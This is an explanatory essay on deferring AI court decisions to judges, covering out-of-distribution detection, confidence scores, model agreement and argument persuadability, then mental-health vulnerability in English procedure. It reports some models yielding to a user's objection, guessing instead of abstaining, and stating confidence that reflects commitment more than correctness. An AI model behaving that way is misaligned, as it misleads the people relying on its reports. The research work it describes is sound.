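In a simplified example, the list has only two numbers, which vary independently. Granted claims average (4, 1), with a standard deviation of 2 for the first number and 0.5 for the second, and refused claims lie much further away. If the credit-card claim is at (6, 1), it differs from the average by 2 on the first number, which is one standard deviation, so D² = 1² = 1. A claim at (4, 3) differs by 2 on the second number, which is four standard deviations, so D² = 4² = 16. Both claims are the same ordinary distance from the average, but the second is much more unusual. If old claims follow a bell curve, a cut-off of about 6 for D² lets 95% of them through, and only the second claim would go to a judge.

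**Likelihood under a model of typical inputs.** A separate model learns to predict each word of the old claims from the words before it. When a new claim of L words arrives, the detector computes

score = (1/L) × the sum of log p(word | earlier words)

Stock phrases such as "the defendant failed to pay" contain mostly predictable words, whose log probabilities are close to zero. Unexpected words have low probabilities and lower the claim's average log probability. A claim with a very low average counts as unfamiliar.

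### Unsure, unusual or from somewhere else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether a case comes from a different population from the training cases. The highest class probability measures whether the classifier is unsure which outcome fits, and the distance measures whether its representation of the case is unusual.

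Most of their experiments used photographs. In one, they trained a model to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The model had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so its representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to pick out the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

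A debt classifier could make the same mistake with a forged signature. It has learned to separate claims that judges grant from claims they refuse, perhaps by the account history and the number of missed payments. If someone forges the defendant's signature on a loan, the file still contains a contract, a full history and four missed payments. Unless forgery was common in the old claims, learning about signatures would have done little to improve the classifier's predictions during training. It may therefore place the claim close to ordinary debts and give it a 95% chance of being granted.

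A better way of measuring distance wouldn't necessarily help, because the representation may not contain the relevant information. Li and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on internal representations of images, each labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. A real detector wouldn't have those labels, yet the classifier still couldn't cleanly separate the two groups in the harder collections. Even with representations from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect. The classifier could only draw a straight boundary, so a more flexible one might have done somewhat better.

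The scores also produce false alarms. A photograph that contains both a desk and a lamp lowers an image classifier's confidence in any one label, even though such photographs are common in its training data. The legal equivalent is an ordinary claim on which judges often disagree. The claim should go to a judge because its outcome is uncertain, but a note calling it "unfamiliar" would lead the judge to look for unusual features it doesn't have.

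They also tested a text model that classifies how one sentence relates to another. They set a threshold that let through 95% of the familiar examples, but it also let through more than 92% of the examples from two other collections of sentences. The model's confidence may have been justified for one of these collections, which involved the same task in a different style. A court would often want software to cope with a new style instead of deferring every time.

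Training a system to detect unfamiliar cases can make it worse at handling unusual versions of familiar ones. One common method, outlier exposure, trains the model to give low-confidence answers on a large collection of unrelated examples. It made an image model better at detecting most kinds of new object but cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. In a court, similar training might help the software detect a new kind of dispute but make it worse at reading a routine reply in broken English.

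Another remedy is to add an "anything else" category. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that category correctly but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A court could collect forged-signature claims and train its software to recognise them. That seems worth doing, but it wouldn't prepare the software for other unfamiliar cases, such as the loan that a shopping assistant took out.

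Checking whether several models disagree doesn't solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar cases either, because models tend to agree more as their training data grows, even on cases unlike any in that data. Ten classifiers trained on the same 50,000 claims could all be confident about the forged loan.

Likelihood looks more promising because it concerns the case itself and not the outcome, but it describes only one population. Suppose ordinary files average 10 pages and files from a new kind of dispute average 12, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one page. A perfect model of ordinary files gives an 8-page file and a 12-page file the same likelihood. Yet 12-page files are about 7 times as common among the new files as among the ordinary ones, while 8-page files are about 400 times as common among the ordinary ones. Telling these files apart requires information about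 the new population, which the detector doesn't have.

### When detection is possible at all

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these failures are faults in particular methods or whether no method could succeed. It calls detection learnable if some method, given only familiar cases, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of cases grows. The method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar populations under consideration, because nobody knows in advance which cases will turn up.

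A system can't, in general, learn to detect cases unlike those it was trained on if both kinds can produce identical files. Suppose it was trained only on genuine loans and now receives files that show a $2,400 loan, four missed payments and no reply. Some of the signatures are genuine and some are forged, but the files read the same. If most of these files involve forgeries, the best rule is to flag them all. If only a small minority do, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to flag none. The system can't learn which rule is right from genuine loans alone, even with another million of them.

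Detection can be impossible even when the populations don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved this under a weaker requirement, that the method succeed eventually, without anyone needing to know how many cases it will take. Detection is difficult because any set of past claims has gaps. A new claim that falls in a gap may be an ordinary one of a sort that hasn't come up yet, or it may be something different.

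But their main results are more hopeful. With extra assumptions about the two populations, detection becomes learnable again.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Does detection eventually work? | Is there a limit, known in advance, on how many cases it takes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not in general | No |
| A minimum distance between the populations | Yes | Yes, if familiar cases lie within a region of limited size |
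| Either population's density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Familiar cases fill a convex region, with a continuous density | Yes | No |

(A region is convex if everything on a straight line between two points in it is also in it.)

A dispute over a will that ends up in the debt court by mistake probably satisfies the first of these assumptions, because its vocabulary is so different. Cases that fall under a legal exception often don't. If a rule protects soldiers on active duty from default orders, a soldier's file may differ from other debt files in only one line, or not at all if the lender left out the defendant's occupation.

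Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data tends to have convenient properties of this kind. Fang and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. The two views are compatible for courts, where detectors are likely to be good at catching stray files from another area of law but poor at catching an exception hidden in a routine file.

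### Detectors for text in 2026

A language model produces a representation for every word or piece of a word, and the usual detectors average these before measuring the distance. The average can hide what makes a file strange. For example, if familiar documents contain one word at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while unfamiliar ones contain one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1), both kinds average to (0, 0). Averaging could likewise hide one strange paragraph in a 40-page file.

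Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (*AP-OOD*, 2026) replaced the plain average with learned weights, so that the detector can give particular words more weight. They tested it on a model trained to summarise one collection of news articles, using articles from other outlets, forum posts and casual conversations as the unfamiliar text. With the threshold set to let 95% of familiar text through, the detector let through 4.67% of the unfamiliar text, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method that also worked from the input.

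The improvement was much smaller for a model that translates English into French, where the share fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%. One of the unfamiliar collections was legal text. The new detector's AUROC on it was 0.63 when it used the model's representation of the input and 0.57 when it used the output, and it missed almost nine in ten of the legal passages. Perhaps the translation model was trained on a lot of official prose, so legal text wasn't very different from its training data. Still, a good result on news articles doesn't guarantee a good result on legal documents.

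In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector for harmful chatbot requests that learns only from acceptable ones. It uses about 40,000 ordinary requests and three separate models that convert text into numbers, and it flags whatever lies too far from the ordinary requests. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, the Mahalanobis distance separated toxic text from safe text with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary straight-line distance. Allowing for how much each number normally varies, as the Mahalanobis distance does, can therefore make a large difference.

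On one collection of offensive language, the full detector wrongly flagged only 2.0% of safe text when set to catch 95% of the offensive text, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the offensive examples were social-media posts and the safe ones were instructions to an assistant, so the detector may have partly picked up the difference between a post and an instruction. A court's detector could easily do the same, and flag the defendant who writes like someone posting online instead of the one with an unusual defence. If people with little education or people writing in a second language write this way more often, they would face the unequal delays that Sargeant and colleagues warned about.

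### When nobody knows what the model learned from

All these detectors compare a new case with a known collection of old ones. A court that trained its own classifier on 50,000 claims has that collection, but one that rents a general language model usually doesn't, because the developer keeps the training data secret.

Hofmann and colleagues name two more obstacles. First, when the training data covers an enormous range of text, it is difficult to find anything that is definitely outside it, even for a test. Second, developers train these models in several phases, for example on general text first and then on instructions and human ratings. Tenancy disputes might be very common in the first phase and absent from the later ones, and it isn't obvious which phase should determine whether such a case is unlike the training data.

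One detector was tested on Pythia-160M, a small general language model whose training data is public. The detector's average AUROC across five kinds of unfamiliar text was 0.87. But on companies' annual reports, which are probably closer to court documents than the tweets and 4chan posts in the same test, its AUROC was 0.68, and it classed 91% of the reports as familiar.

Full disclosure of the training data would help less than it might seem, because a model can fail to apply a text it has processed. India's 2018 amendment was old enough to be in the training data of the three models that John and colleagues tested, yet all three got some of the questions about it wrong.

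### What the court has tested

Comparing a new case with those on which the court has checked the software is more practical than comparing it with the training data. The court can define the set of checked cases itself, whatever the model learned from.

Suppose the debt court's judges checked the software on 3,000 claims, all filed in 2024 and 2025 and all about credit cards, personal loans or phone contracts. The court records those limits and sends any claim for unpaid rent to a judge, even if the language model has processed thousands of tenancy cases, because the court has no error rate for rent. The file would give the reason as "no rent claims tested", which a judge can understand much more easily than a distance of 16.

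The limits can cover anything the court records, such as the type and value of the claim, the language of the reply, whether the defendant has a lawyer, and which version of the law applies. Each added limit makes the check stricter, and the number of tested claims that match a new one falls quickly. If only 30 of the 3,000 claims had replies from people without lawyers, the court might reasonably treat such claims as untested, even if the software got all 30 right.

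To check the wording, the court could adapt Ganguly and colleagues' approach, using the 3,000 claims as its collection of typical texts. The court wouldn't need access to the language model's internals, because separate models convert the text into numbers. This check would flag the will dispute and possibly the shopping assistant's loan. It would miss the same kinds of cases as any other distance measure, so it can only supplement the written limits.

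Detecting a change in the whole caseload is easier than judging whether a single file is unusual. If 2% of the claims used to test the software came from online lenders, the court would expect about 10 such claims in a month with 500. If 30 arrive, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though none of the 30 files is strange on its own. The court can then test the software on more online lenders' claims before it clears any more of them.

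Courts need something other than a text detector to catch changes in the law. For example, a new law might require courts, from 1 July, to refuse claims on debts more than four years overdue, where the limit used to be six. A lender files two claims on debts that are five years overdue, one on 30 June and one on 1 July. The files differ only in the filing date, but the first claim should succeed and the second should fail. The software gives both a 93% chance of success, and their Mahalanobis distances and likelihoods are practically the same.

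A detector can't solve this by comparing new claims with old ones, because the change is in the law rather than the text of the claims. Conformal prediction's guarantee fails here too. Somebody has to keep a list of new statutes and overruled precedents, with the date of each change and the kinds of claim it affects. The court can then send every claim on a debt between four and six years overdue to a judge from 1 July until it has retrained or corrected the software and tested it on the new rule.

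This works for changes that someone has noticed and can connect to a field on the claim form. Overrulings are harder to handle this way, because lawyers may argue for years about how far the new precedent reaches, and a broad entry on the list would send most of the caseload back to judges. The list also doesn't catch claims based on a forged signature. Such a claim can be of a tested type, fall under the tested version of the law and use the usual wording, so if the supposed debtor never replies, nothing in the file distinguishes it from a claim for a genuine debt.

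## Asking a language model how sure it is

The debt court's classifier computes a probability for "grant" and one for "refuse" on every claim, so each prediction comes with a confidence score. A general language model produces text, so a court that used one to predict outcomes would have to get the score another way. There are three common methods.

The simplest way to gauge a language model's confidence is to ask the model. A court can tell it to end its answer by rating how confident it is from 0 to 100, and the model might reply "grant, 95". Any model can supply this **stated confidence**, including those that a court can only rent. But the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

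The second method uses the model's **answer probabilities**. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing among them. If it may reply only "grant" or "refuse", the court can read the probability of each. In a variation called P(True), the court shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of "true". Many commercial services hide these probabilities. They are also harder to interpret for longer answers, because the probability is split between phrases that mean the same thing, such as "the claim succeeds" and "judgment for the lender".

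The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, whatever the wording. **Semantic entropy** measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

### Ten answers to one claim

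In one version of the $2,400 credit-card claim, the defendant paid $20 shortly before the time limit for suing ran out, and the lender sued a year later. Suppose the court asks a model ten times whether the claim is in time.

| Meaning of the answer | Outcome | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The $20 payment restarted the time limit | Grant | 6 |
| A payment without a written acknowledgment doesn't restart it | Refuse | 3 |
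| The original time limit hadn't run out | Grant | 1 |

If p is the share of answers in each group, then

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p) = (0.6 × 0.74) + (0.3 × 1.74) + (0.1 × 3.32) = 1.30 bits

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 3.32. If a court sent every claim scoring above 0.5 to a judge, it would not refer a claim with one odd answer in ten, which scores 0.47, but it would refer one with this split.

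The result depends on how finely the court sorts the answers. If it counts only outcomes, the split is seven to three and the entropy falls to 0.88. Ten answers of "grant" with incompatible reasons would score 0, although a judge would want to know that the reasons conflicted. Sorting too finely causes the opposite problem. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, "1998" and "1 October 1998" ended up in separate groups, so the model looked unsure of a date it had given consistently.

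Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a version of entropy based on exact wording. The models are now old, and the questions covered general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, not law.

Resampling can reveal doubt that the answer probabilities miss. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a very small model that chose option D on a multiple-choice question with a probability above 99.9%. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The correct answer was B. (A model that certain would almost always repeat itself under identical settings, so the samples presumably allowed more randomness. A court would have to fix that setting before comparing scores.)

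The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions chosen because many people believe the wrong answer, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Law has many such questions. A model trained on decades of Indian judgments from before the 2018 amendment could state the old rule on specific performance ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0.

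### What a stated number measures

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a confidence with every answer. The questions involved spatial puzzles, exact calculation, recalling particular words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The score was the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875.

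Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, mostly because it stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and was often wrong when it stated more than 80%. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.7% correctly, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, although both models' scores round to 0.103.

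Both models also beat the human tester, who scored 0.105. This was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right. Someone with that accuracy who stated 70.5% confidence every time would score 0.208, so varying the stated confidence halved the volunteer's score. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 0.143, and varying its confidence reduced that by little more than a quarter. By this measure, the volunteer was better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the skill needed to decide when to defer.

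A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model received its own answer and chose whether to submit it to a user or reply "I don't know". The models didn't know about this second stage when they stated their confidence. On average, stated confidence predicted that later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

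Part of that gap could arise even if the model's stated confidence is an honest estimate. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is low, that confidence will predict abstention very well and correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore tested four models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, removing whatever their stated confidence had in common with their answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

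In all 24 combinations of model and question set, the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by between 3 and 26 percentage points, so their abstentions were of some use. But a court that gets "grant, 95" from a model and then asks "are you sure?" isn't getting a second opinion, because the number and the reply largely reflect the same readiness to stand by the answer. In Demir's pilot, GPT-6 Luna's average confidence in wrong holdings was 91%, which fits this pattern.

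In the four models without reasoning, answer probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. In models that reason before answering, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, probably because much of the model's uncertainty appears during the reasoning and not in the final answer. A court using a current reasoning model would have to test both signals on its own cases.

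### Why models guess

A simple example shows the training incentive that Kirichenko and colleagues suspected. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, and only a right answer earns a point. Guessing every time earns about 30 points, while always saying "I don't know" earns none. Training or testing that counts only correct answers will therefore favour a model that guesses.

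One remedy is to state a different scoring rule in the instructions, an idea that Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits to Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns a threshold t. If t is 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain, because answering would earn 0.60 on average and abstaining earns 0.75. This is Chow's rule again, except that the model has to apply it to its own answers.

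Moon tested whether 12 versions of four small open models follow the rule. With the threshold t at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The worst version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. Eight other open models, some with 32 billion parameters, also barely responded to the threshold.

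Leading commercial models may do better. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues that Moon cites, four abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored higher by never answering. A court that tells a model to "decide only if you are at least 90% sure" therefore still can't assume that the 90% has any effect. It is safer to get a confidence score from the model and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold. When Moon did this with P(True), corrected against questions with known answers, the share of questions answered was 46% at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

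Training models to abstain has had mixed results. Moon trained one to follow the scoring rule at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, a threshold not used in training, it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the instructions raised the share to more than 93%. A clerk who tidied up a court's instructions could remove that kind of caution without noticing.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its answers earn. They penalised wrong answers and tested four versions of the method on general-knowledge questions. The error rate among answered questions fell from 43% to between 22% and 31%, but the share answered fell from 79% to between 28% and 46%. The average score was close to what the model would have earned by never answering,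 and no version was reliably better than the others. One difficulty is that this training compares several attempts at the same question. If every attempt gives an answer, a bigger penalty for answering lowers all their scores equally, so the model learns nothing from it.

They had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers, using 8,000 examples marked right or wrong. Compared with the model's own corrected P(True), the selector raised coverage from 20% to 31% and cut selective risk from 23% to 14.5%.

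### When several models agree

A court could also ask different models and defer when they disagree. This works well only if they make different mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same ones. The models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies, and the researchers compared their picks with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten members: five small open models, each with two styles of instruction. The average correlation between members' errors was 0.206. The equivalent number of independent members is

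10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. Mislabelled questions may account for some of this correlation, since three accurate models would all appear to get them wrong.

Suppose two models with that correlation of 0.56 each got 800 of the debt court's 10,000 claims wrong. They would both be wrong on about 476 claims, compared with 64 if their errors were independent. Deferring whenever they disagreed would send 648 claims to a judge and catch 324 of the first model's 800 errors. The error rate among the remaining claims would be about 5%, down from 8%. This is a useful improvement, but much smaller than if the errors were independent, when the rate would be 0.8%.

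Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors less alike. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent members the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Models can also differ widely in how well they know the law, which makes a simple majority vote risky. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right and the worst 57.7%. If several weaker models shared a misconception, they could outvote a stronger one. The multiple-choice scores also overstated the models' competence. When the models had to write answers to other questions, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

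Agreement can also mislead when models check each other's reasoning. In their study of free-expression cases from Strasbourg, Raina and colleagues had three models and three law students rate GPT-5.4's legal analysis. When they rated its thoroughness, chance-corrected agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

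The students agreed more than 0.09 suggests. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all were 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little agreement beyond chance to measure. This narrow range also makes their average a coarse standard for judging the models. Still, a court that had three models approve a draft would mostly learn that the draft fits the models' shared preferences.

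### When only one side argues well

A confidence score is also no more reliable than the material it is based on, much of which the parties supply in court. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far the quality of the arguments sways a model that decides cases. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote short arguments for each side. Twenty model set-ups then decided the cases, with advocates randomly assigned to sides so that differences in the merits would even out across the advocates.

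Across all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on which model was deciding. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the two arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

Some persuasion is proper, because giving someone a hearing means being open to their arguments. The cases had no agreed right answer, and Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges, who are also swayed by good advocates. But the models seemed to respond to something that lawyers don't. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last.

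A further test, with an argument from only one side, came closest to a case with an unrepresented party. Each model first decided a case from the facts alone, then received the same facts with an argument for the side it had decided against.

| Model | Share of decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% |
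| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% |

The ranges cover two reasoning settings for each model. A court might prefer open models like those at the bottom for security, because it can run them on its own computers. When the instructions also included the model's earlier decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed that decision in 55% to 66% of trials, apparently because it treated the new argument as a user's objection and yielded to it.

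An unrepresented defendant would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The facts in the test came from neutral summaries, but in an undefended debt claim the lender supplies the facts as well as the argument. Asking the model ten times wouldn't reveal the problem, because all ten answers would rely on the same one-sided file.

A court could have a second model write the best case for the absent defendant, run the claim again with the arguments in both orders, and defer to a judge if the outcome ever changed. Suttle and Lillis didn't try this as a deferral rule, but their results suggest that it would pick out fragile decisions. The court wouldn't be taking the defendant's side if it used the extra argument only to choose which claims a judge should read. The second model could argue only from the file, so it might raise the time limit but not a hospital stay that nobody had mentioned.

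### Ranking cases and certifying an error rate

Any of these scores is useful if wrong answers score lower than right ones more often than not. The court can then rank its claims by score and send the lowest to judges. To promise that no more than 3% of cleared claims are wrong, the court also has to know the error rate at each score, which changes much more easily than the ranking does.

Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated their selector on one set of general-knowledge questions, then used it unchanged on a second set drawn from real Google searches. Its ranking of answers held up fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85 on the first set and 0.79 on the second. But when it released only answers it rated more than 85% likely to be right, 11% of them were wrong on the first set and 34% on the second. The 34% comes from only about 20 answers in each of three runs, and the true rate was probably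 lower because the automatic marking was too strict. Moon had a similar result: a threshold of 0.75 calibrated on one set of questions did worse on another than never answering.

A vendor's statement that answers above 90% confidence are nearly always right therefore applies to the vendor's test cases. The debt court would have to set its threshold using claims it had already decided, with or without the conformal method. The judges' decisions on those claims would then be the evidence for the error rate, and the court would use the model's score only to place a new claim above or below the threshold.

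The court would also have to recalibrate its threshold whenever the model changed. Partway through Suttle and Lillis's study, one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, went out of service. They had to switch to its successor and rerun the original prompts before they could make any comparisons. A court that rents its model would have the same problem if the provider withdrew it, because the threshold would have been calibrated for the old model.

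## Why mental-health vulnerability matters in a case and where its signs appear

The AI system would give the $2,400 credit-card claim the same confidence score whether the defendant had ignored the lender's letters or was in a psychiatric ward and never received them. A court has to treat these two defendants differently, and how depends on which of at least six legal questions the illness raises.

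### Six legal questions

The first is **capacity to conduct litigation**. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Someone lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up, or communicate a choice. Any one of these is enough. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a man with early dementia might be able to defend a claim over a phone bill but not one over a family trust. A judge decides whether someone has capacity, usually with a doctor's evidence. A person who lacks capacity to run a civil case needs a **litigation friend**, who runs it for them.

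Under the Civil Procedure Rules, steps taken before someone who lacks the mental capacity to conduct their case has a litigation friend normally have no effect. A lender can't get judgment against them just because they didn't reply; it has to apply to a judge. In *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), the UK Supreme Court undid a settlement in which a woman with a brain injury had accepted £12,500 eleven years earlier, although nobody involved had realised that she lacked capacity. So a court may have to reopen a cleared claim even if the file contained no sign of illness.

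**Fitness to plead** is the criminal counterpart. The English test, which dates from 1836, is whether the defendant can understand the charge, decide how to plead, challenge a juror, instruct a lawyer, follow the trial and give evidence. A judge can find someone unfit only on evidence from at least two doctors. A jury may then decide whether the defendant did the act, but it can't convict. *Simon's Law*, by Nocivelli, describes the case of a former boxing coach with dementia. In May 2025, a jury found that he had abused a child decades earlier. He received an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment, and went on the Sex Offenders Register without a conviction.

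The American test, from *Dusky v. United States* (1960), requires a rational as well as a factual understanding of the proceedings. A person with severe depression who understands the charge but pleads guilty because of a delusion that they deserve punishment could pass the English test but fail this one.

The English procedure for finding a defendant unfit applies only in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. Magistrates, who deal with lesser ones, have a substitute under the Mental Health Act 1983, but only for offences that can lead to prison. For the most minor offences they have no formal procedure, though they can adjourn or, in rare cases, stop the prosecution.

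The threshold for **adjustments** is much lower. HMCTS (2024), the agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, defines people as vulnerable when they have a difficulty and need extra support. Examples of this support include audio information, help with a form, and an intermediary, a communication specialist who advises the court on helping someone take part. Many people who need such support have full capacity.

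The **reliability of an admission** is a separate matter. If the defence challenges a confession under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was not obtained by oppression or by anything likely to make it unreliable. Police should bring in an "appropriate adult" to support a vulnerable suspect during an interview.

**Mitigation** has no fixed threshold. The court considers how far the condition reduces the person's responsibility and how a sentence would affect them. A prosecutor may also decide that, because of the person's illness, prosecution is no longer in the public interest. **Immediate risk of harm** is not a question for a judge, because a defendant who writes that they intend to end their life can't wait days for a judge to read the case.

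| Question | Who can assess it | Who acts on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to conduct litigation | Doctor or psychologist | Judge, then the litigation friend |
| Fitness to plead | At least two doctors | Judge |
| Adjustments | The person concerned, or an intermediary | Court staff, a support worker, or the judge at a hearing |
| Reliability of an admission | Psychologist or psychiatrist | Judge |
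| Mitigation | Doctor, or someone who knows the person | Magistrate or judge for the sentence; prosecutor for dropping the case |
| Immediate risk of harm | Whoever reads the message first | Emergency services or a crisis team, and the person's emergency contact |

A flag that contains only the word "vulnerable" leaves the reviewer to work out which row applies.

### A conviction on paper

The Single Justice Procedure (SJP) is a fast way of dealing with minor crimes in England and Wales, such as keeping an untaxed car. Since 2015, one magistrate, supported by a legal adviser, has been able to decide these cases on paper and in private. The offences can't lead to prison. A case stays in the procedure if the defendant pleads guilty or doesn't respond, and goes to an ordinary hearing if they plead not guilty. A person makes every decision, but like the invented debt court, the procedure handles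 thousands of similar files, many with no reply.

The Ministry of Justice described to Parliament how a letter about illness enters such a file. A defendant who pleads guilty, online or by post, can add mitigating circumstances, which appear on the system once the plea is submitted online or scanned in by staff. The prosecutor can then read them but doesn't have to, and the system can't send every guilty plea to the prosecutor first. The magistrate reads the mitigation when deciding the case. If it suggests that the prosecution isn't in the public interest, the magistrate can adjourn and ask the prosecutor to review the case.

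Journalists have found several cases in which this didn't happen. In January 2026, a magistrate in Derby convicted a 77-year-old man with severe dementia of keeping an uninsured car, according to The Independent's *Pensioner with dementia convicted over unpaid car insurance*. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which enforces car tax and insurance, prosecuted him. He did not remember its letters. His brother wrote to the court about the diagnosis and entered a guilty plea for him. The magistrate accepted the plea and gave him a six-month conditional discharge, which means he will not be punished unless he offends again during that time.

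*Outrage as pensioner, 91, with Alzheimer's convicted* (Luck) describes a son who ticked the guilty box for his father, whose car had been uninsured for 11 days while the family sold it. In July, *Outrage as 86-Year-Old With Parkinson's Convicted Over Unpaid DVLA Car Tax* (IBTimes UK) covered a man who had already paid an £80 penalty and asked the court to contact his daughter, who held power of attorney. Both men received absolute discharges. *Grieving widow convicted* (de Wolfe) reports on a 51-year-old woman who had missed a £35.84 tax bill on her late husband's car while arranging his funeral. She received a conditional discharge and had to pay the tax and £85 in costs.

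None of the four had to pay a fine, so the magistrates had probably read the letters and felt some sympathy. But a discharge in the SJP still follows a conviction. The magistrate could reduce the penalty, but the DVLA, which could have dropped the case, doesn't routinely see the letters.

The Derby file also raised issues beyond mitigation, and a careful reader could have found three of the six questions in one letter. A man who was "confused much of the time" may well have been unfit to plead. The guilty plea came from his brother, who was still applying for power of attorney, so it is hard to treat it as the man's own admission. The brother also wrote that he had agreed to buy the car that spring, months before the date of the offence, which at least raises the question of who was keeping it by then.

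These reports can't show how often the procedure goes wrong. Newspapers pick the saddest cases, and when a magistrate sends a letter back and the DVLA drops the prosecution, there is no conviction to write about. The number of cases may explain why a magistrate might miss things. The magistrate who convicted the man with Parkinson's dealt with 60 other car-tax cases that day, and IBTimes UK reports that 1,950 people were prosecuted over untaxed vehicles in a single week.

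### A reform that has stalled

The Magistrates' Association called in 2024 for prosecutors to be required to read mitigation before a case goes to court. The Ministry of Justice then ran a consultation, *Oversight and regulation of private prosecutors in the criminal justice system consultation* (2025), from 6 March to 8 May 2025. The Justice Gap reported that it included a proposal to require this check. The DVLA supported the idea.

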